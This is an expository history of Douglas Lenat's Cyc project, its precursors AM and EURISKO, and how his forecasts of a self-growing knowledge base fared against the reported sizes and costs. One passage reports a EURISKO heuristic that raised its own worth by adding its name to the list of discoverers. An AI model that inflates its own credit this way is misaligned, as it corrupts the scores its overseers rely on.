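# Forecasts that hand-built knowledge bases would learn on their own: the track record

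## What is a hand-built knowledge base, and why was it expected to grow by itself?

A knowledge base is a store of statements in a formal language from which a computer program can draw conclusions. It is hand-built when people write the statements themselves. The best-documented example is Cyc, which the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat began in 1984 at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, a research consortium in Austin, Texas. Cyc was meant to hold common sense, the things that nearly everyone knows and hardly anyone writes down. Lenat expected that once the knowledge base was large enough, the program could use it to read ordinary text and add new statements itself, and that people typing in statements would then no longer be the main source of growth.

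A small example shows the parts. Suppose somebody enters two statements, here in a simplified notation:

- isa(Socrates, Human)
- for every x: if isa(x, Human), then mortal(x)

Both of these are assertions, the first a fact and the second a general rule. In a step called inference, the program substitutes Socrates for x, finds the rule's condition among its facts, and adds mortal(Socrates). The ontology is the system of categories and relations used to express the assertions. Here it consists of the category Human, the property of being mortal, and the relation isa. In a larger ontology, Human would sit under Animal, and somebody could attach mortality to Animal once and let every kind of animal inherit it. Cyc's assertions are written in CycL, its own formal logical language.

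Inference of this kind only derives what the entries already imply. Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, reported roughly a million assertions entered by hand and millions more that the program had inferred from them and stored. If the entries don't imply that Socrates married Xanthippe, someone has to type that fact in, or the program has to get it from a text. The second option requires parsing, the translation of sentences into assertions. Even to parse "Socrates was a man", the program has to pick a sense of "man" (human being or adult male) and decide whether the name refers to the Athenian philosopher or the Brazilian footballer.

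### Brittle programs and costly knowledge

Much of the applied artificial intelligence of the early 1980s consisted of expert systems, programs that work in one specialty, such as medical diagnosis, by applying if-then rules that engineers get from specialists. Lenat reported in *The Nature of Heuristics* (1982) that their builders attributed the programs' impressive performance to the facts and rules of thumb they contained. In *CYC* (1985), the paper that set out the project's plan, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd complained that such programs took a great deal of labour to build and were brittle, meaning that they failed on problems their builders had not foreseen, usually with no sign that anything was wrong.

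Lenat and colleagues illustrate brittleness with a rule from an imaginary medical program, which concludes that a patient has x if the patient answers yes when a doctor asks "do you have x?" The rule fails when x is something that people lie about, such as a history of insanity in the family. The engineer can add an exception, but then has to list the embarrassing topics one by one and revise the list as customs change. Lenat and colleagues argue that the rule makes sense to human readers only because they already know what doctors, patients and interviews are. The program lacks that knowledge, so the rule would work the same way in it if it were written as "if F083(A,B,C) returns D, then F002(B,C) holds."

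They proposed to tie such terms into a general model of the world. In their worked example, the user records only that asking in an interview is a kind of querying. Querying is a kind of communicating, and the entry for communicating lists constraints: the listener must understand the speaker, and the speaker must want to get the message across. The entry for remembering requires accuracy. Negating each constraint gives a way the interview could go wrong. The patient may have misunderstood the question, not wanted to give the true answer, or misremembered. The example lists six such possibilities, and nobody had to think of them in advance. It illustrates a design, and the paper doesn't report how often the method found the right exceptions in practice. Still, the example explains why Lenat thought very general knowledge would be useful in narrow specialties.

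Getting knowledge out of people and into a program by hand is slow and expensive, a problem known as the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. The 1985 paper estimated the labour needed to enter a one-volume desk encyclopedia, which has about 30,000 articles, most of them a paragraph long. At one paragraph per person per day, this would take about 150 person-years, not counting the slower initial work by the researchers themselves. A program that could do some of this on its own would be very useful, and Lenat had already spent years trying to build programs that discovered things.

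### AM and EURISKO

In his Stanford doctoral thesis, *AM* (1976), Lenat described a program for developing new concepts in elementary mathematics. AM started with about a hundred concepts from set theory, such as union, and some 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb. A heuristic might be that if a concept turns out to have very few examples, a slightly looser version of it may be worth defining. AM kept an agenda, a list of small tasks in order of priority, with the reasons for doing each one. One task might be to generalise the concept of prime number because primes had proved so useful. The program took a promising task, applied the relevant heuristics, and added any tasks they generated to the agenda. Lenat reported in *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* (1977) that in an hour AM rediscovered hundreds of familiar concepts and theorems, including the natural numbers and the unique factorisation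 of numbers into primes.

AM then stalled, and Lenat explained why in *EURISKO* (1983). AM represented each concept as a short program in the language Lisp, and it made new concepts by altering those programs. For example, replacing "set" with "list" throughout the definition of a set of sets gives the definition of a list of lists, which is a sensible mathematical object. Lisp and elementary mathematics are so closely related that blind edits to short definitions often gave something useful. As AM built on its own results, the definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and the same edits mostly produced junk. AM needed new heuristics for the concepts it had reached, but it had no way to make them.

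Outsiders had trouble judging how much of AM's success came from its method. Ritchie and Hanna (1984), in *AM*, used the program as their example of the field's bad habit of building impressive programs without clearly stating their theoretical content. They called its techniques "somewhat obscure" and doubted that the control structure was as simple as the thesis claimed. Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), replied that most of the discrepancies came from condensing long pieces of code into brief English phrases. They granted that a few were real inconsistencies and that Lenat ought to have provided the code. They also conceded that Lenat's code for innocent-looking notions such as "similar to" and "not often" had contained a good deal of knowledge about elementary mathematics. This was more damaging to the idea of a program that learns from little, because it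 meant that Lenat had, without quite realising it, built in some of what AM appeared to discover.

Tom Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher at Oregon State University, had a different complaint. He wrote that AM showed interesting and novel behaviour but was a methodological failure, because nobody had done the follow-up studies that would explain its successes and failures. That seems a little hard on Lenat, who did go back to his own program. Haase, writing at MIT in *Discovery Systems* (1987), observed that the promise of AM "was not borne out", but he credited Lenat with trying to explain the problems. He thought this was rare in a field where projects usually get brief attention and are then left alone.

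Lenat built EURISKO to try to solve this problem. If AM stalled because it lacked new heuristics, perhaps a program could discover heuristics the way AM had discovered concepts. EURISKO therefore stored each heuristic as a concept, with a worth between 0 and 1000 that rose or fell with its usefulness, and heuristics could operate on other heuristics. In one case, a rule for generalising frequently successful operations selected a heuristic labelled H12. EURISKO made a looser version of H12 by changing an "and" in its conditions to an "or", but the new version was useless. EURISKO deleted it and wrote several candidate rules that would have prevented the mistake. One of these, which forbade changing "and" to "or" in a heuristic's conditions, was kept after a trial period.

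Getting this far took Lenat about six years. At first each heuristic had one large block of code for its conditions and another for its actions, and edits to these blocks nearly always ruined them. The edits began to yield usable heuristics only after he split the blocks into many specialised fields, which cut the average piece of code from 60 lines to 3. Later, one machine-made heuristic rose almost to the maximum worth. Lenat examined it with some excitement and found that it added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever a valuable conjecture appeared. He ended up putting a small layer of code where the program could not change it.

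EURISKO is best known for playing a war game called Traveller. In the 1981 tournament, players had a trillion imaginary credits to spend on a fleet of spaceships, under rules that filled more than a hundred pages. Most entrants brought about 20 big ships, but EURISKO won with 96 small, slow, heavily armoured ones. The organisers changed the rules, and EURISKO won again in 1982 with a different fleet. Johnson, a journalist who wrote about the tournament, said that the program had designed its fleet on principles it found itself, "with some help from its inventor". Lenat gave himself 60 per cent of the credit and EURISKO 40 per cent, and believed that neither could have won alone. He had added 146 concepts describing the game and supplied a starting design. Over some 1,300 hours of computing, he reviewed the results every 12 hours or so, usually in the morning after an overnight run, removing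 heuristics he thought invalid and rewarding those he liked.

Lenat counted one other field as a success of the same order, the design of three-dimensional microchips, where EURISKO found useful new heuristics and a compact device that computes two logical functions at once. It did less well in mathematics, where it spent about 500 hours and considered a thousand new concepts, of which 200 proved interesting and 11 were valuable heuristics. Lenat noted "sadly" that none of the powerful ones was specific to set theory or number theory. EURISKO's attempts to alter its own control code always produced bugs. Even in Traveller, it ran out of things to try, and over some days the agenda for the game shrank until EURISKO folded it back into the general agenda for games. Lenat concluded that automated discovery works best in fields that people have hardly explored, where a simulation can test each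 idea and the representation suits the operations. EURISKO also needed, on average, one new kind of data field for every seven heuristics it found, in order to write them down.

It is not obvious that these programs needed common sense. Lenat thought its absence had helped EURISKO in the Traveller game, because the program searched with few preconceptions about what a good fleet looks like. But he remarked in the same paper that a machine could not be expected to find much in well-explored fields until it matched the breadth of human knowledge and the human stock of metaphors. By 1985 the lack of broad knowledge had become the main diagnosis. Lenat and colleagues wrote that decades of work on machine learning, automatic programming and language understanding had convinced them that none of these would scale up without a large base of real-world knowledge.

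### The argument for priming the pump

The case for Cyc, in the form that Lenat gave it in 1995, can be laid out in four steps:

1. A program cannot understand ordinary text without common sense.
2. A program learns new things only at the edge of what it already has.
3. People can enter enough common sense by hand to get past both obstacles.
4. Reading and learning will then supply the rest.

The first step rests on examples. In "The box is in the pen", the pen must be an enclosure, and in "The pen is in the box", it is probably something to write with. A program can't work this out from the grammar. It needs to know that boxes are mostly bigger than writing pens and smaller than enclosures. Similarly, "they" means the police in "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", but the demonstrators if the sentence ends "because they advocated violence". Readers switch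 without noticing because they know roughly what police and demonstrators do. Lenat maintained that statistics about which words occur together do not resolve such questions, whereas a few facts about boxes or policemen make them trivial. Writers leave those facts out. Lenat's own samples of what Cyc contained include the assertion that you have to be awake to eat, which no encyclopedia would state.

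The claim about learning goes back to the 1985 paper, which took it from Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence. Minsky's idea was that people seldom learn something wholly new. They find the nearest thing they already know and record the differences, which is why a child might ask whether a Volkswagen will grow up to be a big car. A program that knows almost nothing has nothing to compare new things with. On this view, AM, EURISKO and the rest had all tried to learn from too little knowledge, and nobody had yet built a program that started with broad knowledge.

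Together, the two claims create a circular problem, because a program would gain knowledge by reading but needs knowledge to read or learn. Lenat planned to "prime the pump" by having people write a million assertions by hand. These would form a critical mass, and from then on the program would collect more knowledge through language understanding and machine learning. He expected this change to begin in the mid-1990s. He recalled that he and Mary Shepherd, who started the work with him, had thought their chances of success were small but had seen no alternative.

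The 1985 plan included a way to test whether a million assertions, or any number that people could feasibly type, would be enough. The team would begin with about 400 encyclopedia articles that were as different from one another as possible. For each, they would encode what the article stated and then everything its author had assumed. For a three-sentence article on coke, the fuel, they wrote down that half a piece of coke is still a piece of coke, that processes usually leave residues where the inputs were, and that nobody runs an industrial process unless the product is worth more than the ingredients. In the autumn of 1985, they still had to add dozens of new common-sense entries for an average article. Lenat and colleagues guessed that after a few thousand articles the rate would settle at about one new entry for every ten articles. If the rate did not fall, they wrote, that would be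 an interesting finding about common sense, and they might need to organise the knowledge differently to stop it from "continuing to explode in size".

After the first 400 articles, a staff of 10 to 50 people was to enter the remaining 99 per cent by copying and editing existing entries. This plan relied more on manual work than the later account's comparison to a pump suggests. To add Britannia metal, an alloy, someone would copy the entry for pewter and change what differed. To add patients, they could start from students, since both are people who receive a service. Builders of expert systems already worked this way. The method saves more effort as the knowledge base grows, because the chance of finding a close match goes up. Copying also keeps different people's entries consistent.

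Analogy was expected to speed up the work further. Suppose Cyc has recorded a correspondence between medicine and warfare, with bacteria matching enemy soldiers and drugs matching weapons. If it has a warfare rule about infiltrators who undermine the enemy from within but no medical counterpart, the program can propose one and make most of the substitutions itself. It can also turn the attribute "susceptible to drugs" into "susceptible to weapons". Lenat and colleagues also imagined running Cyc overnight, as Lenat had run EURISKO, to collect analogies for later use.

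Machine reading has only a minor place in the 1985 plan. The paper says that an electronic encyclopedia would be of little use, because the programs of the day could draw practically nothing from raw text. It mentions letting Cyc "read" some of the remaining articles only as something to try if the people entering knowledge fell behind. Ten years later, reading and learning had become the purpose of the project. This change matters because copy-and-edit makes each entry easier to write without changing where the knowledge comes from. Whoever copies the entry for pewter still has to know, or look up, how Britannia metal differs. An analogy can suggest that there may be a medical version of the infiltrator rule, but somebody has to find out whether any treatment works that way. A knowledge base could take in such facts without a person supplying them only if it got them from text or experiments,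 and Cyc had not yet shown that easier entry would lead to competent reading.

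## What would growth without people require?

The picture of a primed pump leaves open how much work people would still have to do once the pump was running. Lenat (1989), in *When Will Machines Learn?*, predicted "a kind of crossover", after which it would be cost-effective to enlarge Cyc by having it learn "mostly on its own" and from online texts. That sentence contains two claims. A method can be cost-effective and still keep a large staff busy, and a program can learn on its own at great expense. Lenat also argued that a system learns more, and faster, the more it already knows, which suggests growth that speeds up. It helps to separate these ideas:

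- Crossover is the point at which adding knowledge by machine reading costs less than entering it by hand, with people still checking the results.
- Unattended growth means that a knowledge base adds assertions that stay reliable although no person checks or corrects them.
- Self-sustaining growth is unattended growth in which each addition makes at least one further correct addition possible.

Lenat's description of what would follow the hand-building phase doesn't fit neatly under any of these. He expected people to give the system a graded series of readings, ask it thought-provoking questions, and help it with hard passages by suggesting a good metaphor. The system could learn a lot this way, but it would still need people to teach it.

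The sums below use round numbers for illustration, except for some figures from Cyc's builders.

### Crossover

Suppose a program reads text and proposes assertions, and a person needs r minutes to check each one. If a share p of the proposals is correct, the person checks 1/p proposals on average to find a correct one, so each correct addition takes r/p minutes of checking. For example, if a check takes 2 minutes and half the proposals are correct, each correct addition takes 4 minutes.

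Lenat wrote in 2022 that entering a rule by hand took about 80 minutes, including the time to get the knowledge from someone and to debug and test the rule. Reading would then take a twentieth of the time. At 2,000 working hours a year, ten million correct additions would take about 333 person-years by reading and about 6,667 by hand.

That is a large saving, but 333 person-years of work would still take a staff of 50 almost seven years, and the next ten million additions would take them another seven. Even if the program never made a mistake, checking ten million proposals at 2 minutes each would take 167 person-years. As long as people check every proposal, the labour grows in proportion to the number of proposals.

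Crossover is also a low standard. With 2-minute checks, reading matches the 80 minutes that hand entry takes when p is only 2.5 per cent, which means the program is wrong 39 times out of 40. A project could therefore truthfully announce that it had reached crossover with a program that reads very badly.

The 80-minute figure is also uncertain. The University of Mannheim's lecture slides *Public Knowledge Graphs* (2025) give an early estimate for Cyc of 350 person-years for 250,000 rules, or 168 minutes per rule. But by 1995, when Cyc held a million hand-entered assertions, Lenat and colleagues had spent only about a person-century on it, or about 12 minutes per assertion. Many of those assertions were short entries such as "Surgeons are doctors", which take less time to write than a rule with several conditions.

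A fair test of crossover would time both methods on the same kind of knowledge, hold them to the same standard of correctness, and count the time that specialists spend preparing the tools. *Knowledge Begets Knowledge*, by Witbrock, Matuszek and colleagues at Cycorp, the company Lenat set up to carry on the project, reported some of the numbers needed. It described the tools Cycorp was trying out around 2004. With one tool, lightly trained people entered 96 facts an hour, or about one every 40 seconds, by filling in English forms about terrorist attacks. Many of the entries turned out to be wrong, but this rate is still much harder to beat than 80 minutes. A reading program that took 4 minutes per correct fact would be much slower than people using the forms.

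Another Cycorp tool did better than the forms. It searched web pages about a category, such as cafés, for nouns that could fit a given relation, such as what cafés sell, and a reviewer picked the right ones. Reviewers judged 609 suggestions an hour and accepted 414 as true. This makes r about 6 seconds and p about 68 per cent, or roughly 9 seconds per correct fact. For simple facts like these, the tool seems to have passed crossover, not counting the specialists' work in choosing the relations. But the program's reading was limited, since it only suggested nouns and the reviewer decided whether the relation held.

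Rules were harder. A learning program generated about 300 rules from facts already in Cyc, and a reviewer could judge about 20 an hour. Only 7.5 per cent were correct as they stood, so it took 40 minutes of checking, on average, to get each correct rule. Human experts in earlier experiments had taken half as long, writing about three rules an hour. Another 35 per cent of the program's rules needed only minor editing. If we include those, the program's rules took less human time than the experts' provided that the average edit took less than about 16 minutes.

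Checking time also depends on what the reviewer knows. When Cyc guessed new sentences from its existing knowledge, reviewers could judge about four a minute if they were allowed to skip any they were unsure of. They managed one a minute on unfamiliar material about the policies of terrorist organisations, where they had to find out whether each sentence was true. Almost anyone can check common sense, but a knowledge base that learns chemistry or tax law by reading will need chemists and tax lawyers to check it, or reviewers with enough time to look things up.

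### Unattended growth

A knowledge base can grow without a matching rise in human labour only if people stop checking every assertion. Suppose people build a base of one million assertions by hand, 98 per cent of them correct, and the program then adds nine million more that nobody checks, 50 per cent of them correct. The base would then hold 5.48 million correct assertions out of ten million, or about 55 per cent.

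Someone searching a collection that contains errors can perhaps throw out the bad answers. Errors do more harm to inference, because a conclusion often depends on several assertions at once. If a conclusion needs five independent assertions and each is 90 per cent reliable, all five are correct about 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵). At 98 per cent reliability, all five are correct about 90 per cent of the time, and at 55 per cent, about 5 per cent. A knowledge base used for this kind of reasoning would therefore need unattended additions about as reliable as the hand-entered ones.

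Cyc reaches conclusions by comparing the arguments for and against them, not by multiplying probabilities. Lenat and colleagues originally gave each assertion a numeric certainty, but they dropped the scheme because it becomes unmanageable when dozens of people are making up numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules. They made most assertions true by default instead. Comparing arguments can keep a bad assertion from producing a wrong conclusion if the base also contains a reason to doubt it. If the program misreads a sentence about an obscure alloy, the base will probably contain no such reason, and the mistake will stand. The 59 per cent is an outsider's estimate of how often a chain of five assertions would hold, but Cyc's method does not eliminate the problem.

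To confirm unattended growth, the builders would have to stop making corrections and let the program run. Judges would periodically draw a random sample of the newest additions and measure their precision, the share that is correct, without giving the program their verdicts. Precision would have to stay high from one sample to the next. A sample from the whole base would be misleading because the hand-entered part would raise the average. Having someone delete the bad categories every few weeks would also invalidate the test, or at least make it a test of a different claim.

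### Self-sustaining growth

Reliable additions might still dry up. Suppose each correct assertion makes it possible to add b further correct ones. Once a program knows that pewter is an alloy, for example, it might be able to parse a sentence about pewter tankards that it had failed on before. If the base starts with N assertions, it gains bN in the first round, b²N in the second, and so on, and the total is

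N × (1 + b + b² + b³ + …).

If b is below 1, the total levels off at N/(1 − b). With b = 0.8, a starting stock of one million grows to 1.8 million, then 2.44 million, and eventually levels off at five million, five times what people typed in. If b is exactly 1, every round adds another million. If b is above 1, each round adds more than the last until the usable text runs out. AM, which stalled after its early discoveries, behaved rather like a system with b below 1.

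It is hard to tell from the early rounds which kind of system one has. Starting from a million, a base with b = 0.95 reaches about 5.3 million after five rounds, and one with b = 1.05 reaches about 6.8 million. Both would look like successes in a progress report, but the first can never exceed 20 million. A better test is whether each batch of correct additions is smaller than the one before.

Even if the batches grew, the cause could simply be more text, better software or a faster computer. In a proper test, the builders would keep an unchanged copy of the base from before the latest batch of additions. They would then give that copy and the enlarged base the same new text and software, and count the correct assertions that only the enlarged base could extract. Dividing that count by the number of correct additions in the batch estimates b.

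The model gives some support to Lenat's hopes. Suppose each correct assertion leads to 1.6 new proposals. If half the proposals are correct, b is 0.8 and growth stops. If 70 per cent are correct, b is 1.12 and growth continues. A moderate improvement in reading could therefore be enough to sustain growth, so it is not unreasonable to expect a sudden turning point.

But in this model, no number of hand-entered assertions is a critical mass by itself. If b stays at 0.8, a knowledge base that starts with ten million hand-entered assertions will grow to fifty million and then stop. Entering more assertions by hand leads to self-sustaining growth only if b rises with the size of the base and passes 1. The pump metaphor depends on this assumption, which is an empirical claim.

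### What the arithmetic leaves out

The sums assume that each proposal came from one sentence and was not checked against anything else, but many texts repeat the same facts. Suppose half of a program's proposals are correct, and a second source confirms 30 per cent of the correct ones but only 5 per cent of the wrong ones. If the program keeps only confirmed proposals, their precision rises from 50 to about 86 per cent, although it discards 70 per cent of the correct ones. This works only if the sources are independent. Websites copy from each other, and a program that misreads a phrase in one source will misread it in the others. Repetition also helps least with common sense, which writers seldom state even once.

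Consistency checks also help, and they are one of the better arguments for starting with a large hand-built base. Witbrock and colleagues give the example of an entry making Michael Witbrock a piece of lawn furniture, which Cyc can reject because it already contains the rule that no animal is a manufactured product. An unknown country in a report of an attack is probably a mistake, since Cyc already lists most countries, whereas an unknown person may just be someone new. If such checks removed half the wrong proposals and none of the correct ones, precision would rise from 50 to 67 per cent. Adding nine million entries without human review would then leave the base about 70 per cent correct instead of 55.

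The checks reject impossible statements but miss false ones that are possible. Witbrock and colleagues give the example of an implausible guess that Mel Gibson is affiliated with Al-Qaida, which breaks no rule about what kinds of things can be affiliated with each other. They suggested having several volunteers vote on doubtful entries, which would still require people. They also considered having the program look for confirmation in other texts, but called this "a very open research problem".

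The largest omission is that p and b would change as the base grew. Lenat had reasons to expect them to rise. He reported that Cyc already used its knowledge to guess at entries, detect subtle conflicts and find gaps, and that each new fact was taking less and less work to enter, but he gave no measurements. The saving, if real, was in hand entry, so it would make crossover harder to reach, because machine reading would have to take even less work to beat it.

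Suppose p improves steadily, and the nine million unattended additions arrive in nine equal batches, with precision rising from 50 per cent in the first to 98 per cent in the last. The finished base is still only about 76 per cent correct, unless the program goes back and removes its early mistakes. The builders would do better to keep checking additions until precision was high, and only then stop checking. Precision could also fall through semantic drift, in which a category gradually gets worse because the system learns from its own earlier mistakes. As for b, more knowledge should make harder sentences readable, but the program will probably read the easy ones first, and the more it has read, the more often the next sentence will repeat something it already has.

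## What did Cyc's builders forecast, and what happened by each date?

Lenat usually predicted the year, and often the size, at which Cyc would stop depending on people to type in its knowledge. His forecasts are therefore easier to check than most predictions about artificial intelligence. The sizes are harder to check than the years because Cyc's builders changed what they were counting, so it helps to start with how large the knowledge base became and what it cost.

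### Size and cost

Lenat counted about half a million entries in 1989 and about a million hand-entered assertions in 1995. *Birth of a Thinking Machine*, Hiltzik's 2001 profile for the Los Angeles Times, gave totals of 1.4 million assertions, 500 person-years of work and $50 million. The funders included the Defense Department, the drug company GlaxoSmithKline and Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen. WIRED's *One Genius' Lonely Crusade to Teach a Computer Common Sense* (2016) put the knowledge base at 15 million rules. The latest totals are in *Cyc*, Yuxi Liu's 2025 critical history of the project.

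| Year | Reported size | Labour so far | Cost so far | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | about 500,000 entries | – | – | Lenat |
| 1995 | about 1 million hand-entered assertions, plus millions inferred | about 100 person-years | – | Lenat |
| 2001 | more than 1.4 million assertions | about 500 person-years | $50 million | Hiltzik |
| 2016 | 15 million rules | – | – | WIRED |
| 2025 | 30 million rules | 2,000 person-years | $200 million | Liu |

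The entries counted in 1989 and the assertions counted in 1995 are different units. In the original design each concept had a frame, which is like a form with slots to fill in. The frame for coke, the fuel, had a slot for its colour and another for the process that produces it. Slots suit facts that link one thing to one other thing, but they are clumsy for "Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio", which involves three things, and for "every married person married someone". Around 1990 the team moved to a language based on predicate calculus, the standard notation of formal logic, in which a single assertion can contain several variables. One general assertion could then replace many filled slots, while a complicated slot might need several assertions to replace it. There is no fixed ratio between the two units, so the real increase may be larger or smaller than the rise from half a million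 to a million.

Even in the new language, the number of assertions depends on the builders' style. Lenat gave the example of the thousand or so occupations in Cyc. Someone could enter a million statements such as "Surgeons are rarely masons". Cyc's builders instead entered one rule that two occupations are more or less separate unless one is a kind of the other, along with a thousand statements such as "Surgeons are doctors". The program can draw much the same conclusions either way, though the first version is about a thousand times larger. Lenat called the precise number of assertions a "red herring", and he was right on the technical point. But in 1989 he had used the number of entries to mark when Cyc would begin to learn on its own.

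The labour figures are rough too. A hundred person-years over eleven years means an average staff of nine, but Hiltzik wrote that the teams had occasionally exceeded 100 people. If we take the totals for 1995 and 2001 at face value, another 400 person-years added only 400,000 assertions, or two hours per assertion, compared with 12 minutes up to 1995. That comparison is probably unfair to the later staff, who also wrote software, built applications for customers and replaced old assertions with better ones. Still, the figures don't support the idea that adding an assertion took less work over time.

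Liu's totals for labour and money fit the 2001 figures well. Cycorp then had a staff of 65, who over another 23 years would add about 1,500 person-years to the 500 already spent. Hiltzik's figures and Liu's both come to $100,000 per person-year. This agreement makes Liu's totals plausible, though it could also mean that they were extrapolated in this way.

The 30 million rules are harder to trace. WIRED's figure for 2016 was 15 million, but one published count for 2017 is about 24.5 million assertions. The increase probably reflects a different way of counting more than real growth. Most of the "rules" in each total must be simple facts, or statements that software produced or copied from elsewhere. Lenat gave 80 minutes as the time needed to enter a rule with several conditions. At that rate, 15 million would take 10,000 person-years, five times Liu's figure for the whole project.

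### The forecasts

The earliest estimate dates from 1983, before the project began. In a 2001 magazine article by the journalist Clive Thompson, excerpted in Afflictor's blog post *It Was Just Barely Doable*, Lenat recalled expecting the work to take twenty years and tens of millions of dollars. He had put the chance of success at 10 to 20 per cent. The first dated forecasts in print came in the 1985 plan. Halfway through the planned decade, Lenat and his colleague R. V. Guha published *CYC: A Midterm Report* (1990), which argued that the project might be over by 1995.

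| Made in | By whom | Size or condition | Due | What happened | Growth promised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1983 | Lenat, as recalled in Afflictor's excerpt | Twenty years, tens of millions of dollars | about 2004 | People were still entering and checking knowledge | None specified |
| 1985 | Lenat and colleagues | 400 varied encyclopedia articles, about 10,000 frames | before 1988 | About 100,000 concepts by 1995, in a redesigned language | None: hand entry |
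| 1985 | Lenat and colleagues | About 30,000 articles | 1993 | The team turned to common sense instead | None: hand entry |
| 1989 | Lenat | About 5 million entries | mid-1990 | About 1 million assertions in 1995 | None: hand entry |
| 1989 | Lenat | About 50 million entries, then learning "mostly on its own" | end of 1994 | Missed on size; people were still typing in 2001 | Crossover |
| 1990 | Lenat and Guha | Project might conclude | about 1995 | It continued as a company, Cycorp | None specified |
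| 1991 | Press figure | About 10 million facts | 1994 or 1995 | About 1 million assertions in 1995 | None specified |
| 1995 | Lenat | About 1 million assertions, with support for reading and learning | Under way; high hopes for the next ten years | By about 2004, tools that suggested entries for people to review | Crossover at most |
| 2001 | Lenat | 100 million assertions | 2007 | 15 million in 2016 | None specified |
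| 2001 | Lenat | Learning by experiment | after about 2011 | No such experiments among the uses described in 2016 | Self-sustaining growth, if the results led to more |
| 2015 | Lenat | Pump 95 per cent primed | No date | Sold to businesses the next year | Implied, but not defined |
| 2016 | Lenat | Cyc essentially done | No date | Customers' projects still needed new knowledge | None specified |

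The 1991 press figure, the two 2001 forecasts and the 2015 and 2016 statements rest on weaker evidence than the others. They come second-hand rather than from a paper by Lenat, so their exact wording shouldn't carry much weight.

### The plan to type in an encyclopedia

The 1985 plan mostly forecast how much knowledge people would enter by hand. Lenat and colleagues expected the first stage, which covered one example of each type of article, to produce about 10,000 frames, half of them for very general concepts. The second stage would run from 1988 to 1993 and take 150 person-years, equivalent to 25 people over six years, which fits the planned staff of 10 to 50. They left the systematic entry of more detailed knowledge, and any commercial products, to the mid and late 1990s.

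They also wrote down what failure would look like, which researchers seldom do. If the system could not handle an example of every type of article after a few years, it would be "time to rethink the entire project". If the representation language still needed frequent additions as new articles came in, they would have to redesign it from the bottom. Something close to the second case happened when frames and slots proved inadequate and the team adopted predicate calculus. Lenat later presented the change as evidence that a large project must be willing to alter even its foundations. That seems reasonable, but it also means the team was too confident in 1985 that the field understood representation well enough to begin.

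The first stage probably met its target for size, if not on time. By 1995 Cyc had about 100,000 concepts, ten times the number of frames the plan called for. At the planned rate, the 100 person-years spent by then would have covered only about 20,000 of the encyclopedia's 30,000 articles, even if nobody had worked on anything else. But the team was doing other work by then. In the 1995 article, Lenat placed most of the daily activity in specialised contexts such as weddings, camping trips and supermarket shopping. The project had changed its target, perhaps sensibly, since nobody else would write down common sense.

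Cyc's builders also wanted it to find analogies that would help people enter knowledge. They planned to measure progress by how often, and how usefully, the staff relied on these analogies. In 1985 Lenat expected analogy to take over much of the editing, but ten years later his account of the technical lessons learned did not discuss it.

None of this directly tests whether a large knowledge base can learn by reading. The plan kept machine reading in reserve, so Cyc's builders could have missed every deadline and still been right that such learning was possible. The first forecast that tested this claim came four years later.

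### Two tenfold increases

In *When Will Machines Learn?*, a 1989 paper he wrote alone for the journal *Machine Learning*, Lenat expected the half-million entries to grow tenfold by the middle of 1990 and tenfold again by the end of 1994, around when the crossover would come. He joked that the answer to the title might be "September 1, 1994", ten years to the day after the project started. He also "fully" expected Cyc to set off a renaissance in machine learning, and other researchers to consider him one of them again in the later 1990s.

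For the first increase, the team expected to add 4.5 million entries in about a year, after taking five years to reach half a million. At 12 minutes each, the average that Lenat's 1995 figures imply, this would have needed 450 people. All 50 million entries would have fitted into the labour the project had used by 1995 only if each had taken about 14 seconds. Lenat thought that entries were getting easier, and Cyc might have generated many of the later ones itself, but nothing in his article made a fiftyfold reduction in labour per entry likely.

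Lenat wrote that the crossover "was and still is" scheduled for 1994, which suggests the date had been in the plan from the start. It may have been in his own plan, but the 1985 paper did not mention a crossover. The earliest dated promise of learning "mostly on its own" therefore seems to be from 1989, halfway to the project's deadline.

Both parts of the forecast about size failed by a wide margin. Counting the millions of assertions that Cyc had inferred and stored by 1995 narrows the gap, but those assertions only spelled out what people had already entered.

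At best, the crossover came about ten years late, and only for some simple facts. The web-searching tool that Witbrock and colleagues described in about 2004 seems to have beaten hand entry on these, but people still chose the relations and approved every fact, so the system was not learning mostly on its own.

Vaughan Pratt, a computer scientist at Stanford, tested Cyc for two and a half hours around the time of the 1994 deadline, with a Cyc engineer at his side. Hiltzik's article dates the session to 1984, when the project had barely begun, but this is almost certainly a slip for 1994. Pratt was impressed that Cyc could flag inconsistencies between databases. But when he asked it common-sense questions, including "Can people run?" and "How big is the Earth?", it seemed to get lost searching its own contents. "Cyc didn't know what it knew," he told Hiltzik. Cycorp's programmers later told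 him that they had fixed the flaw. One session is a small sample, but the result is worrying because a program that can't find what it knows about running can't use that knowledge to interpret a sentence about a runner.

### From fifty million to one million

The midterm report and the 1991 press figure both still gave a deadline of about 1995. The press figure was 10 million facts, a fifth of what Lenat had expected to have by then.

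In the 1995 article, Lenat lowered the requirement again, putting the critical mass at a million axioms. That was about the size Cyc had just reached, and he wrote that it had been the aim from the start. Only six years before, he had published a figure of fifty million entries. A million assertions in the new language may have held as much as fifty million old entries would have, but he gave no such conversion.

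The claim about learning had also become weaker. In 1995, Cyc was "moving toward the transition point" at which it would support language understanding and machine learning, and Lenat had very high hopes for both over the next ten years. This forecast is hard to prove wrong, because a knowledge base can support reading by choosing the right sense of "pen" for another group's language program while people still enter all the knowledge. If we read it as a forecast of crossover by 2005, the result is the same partial success with simple facts.

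Lenat did have results to show by this time. One of the main worries in 1985 had been that a knowledge base would fall into contradiction with dozens of people working on it, and the team had prevented that. It also had working prototypes that retrieved captioned pictures and found impossible entries in personnel records, such as an employee hired before being born. In July 1998 the Pentagon gave the teams behind Cyc and a dozen other systems some 300 pages of data to encode, followed by complicated strategic questions. According to the company, Cyc scored better than all the others put together. Each team had programmed the material into its own system, so the result is evidence of what Cyc could do with knowledge that people had given it.

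### The targets of 2001

The next target was 100 million assertions by 2007. To reach it from 1.4 million, Cyc would have had to double every year, but between 1995 and 2001 it had grown by about 6 per cent a year.

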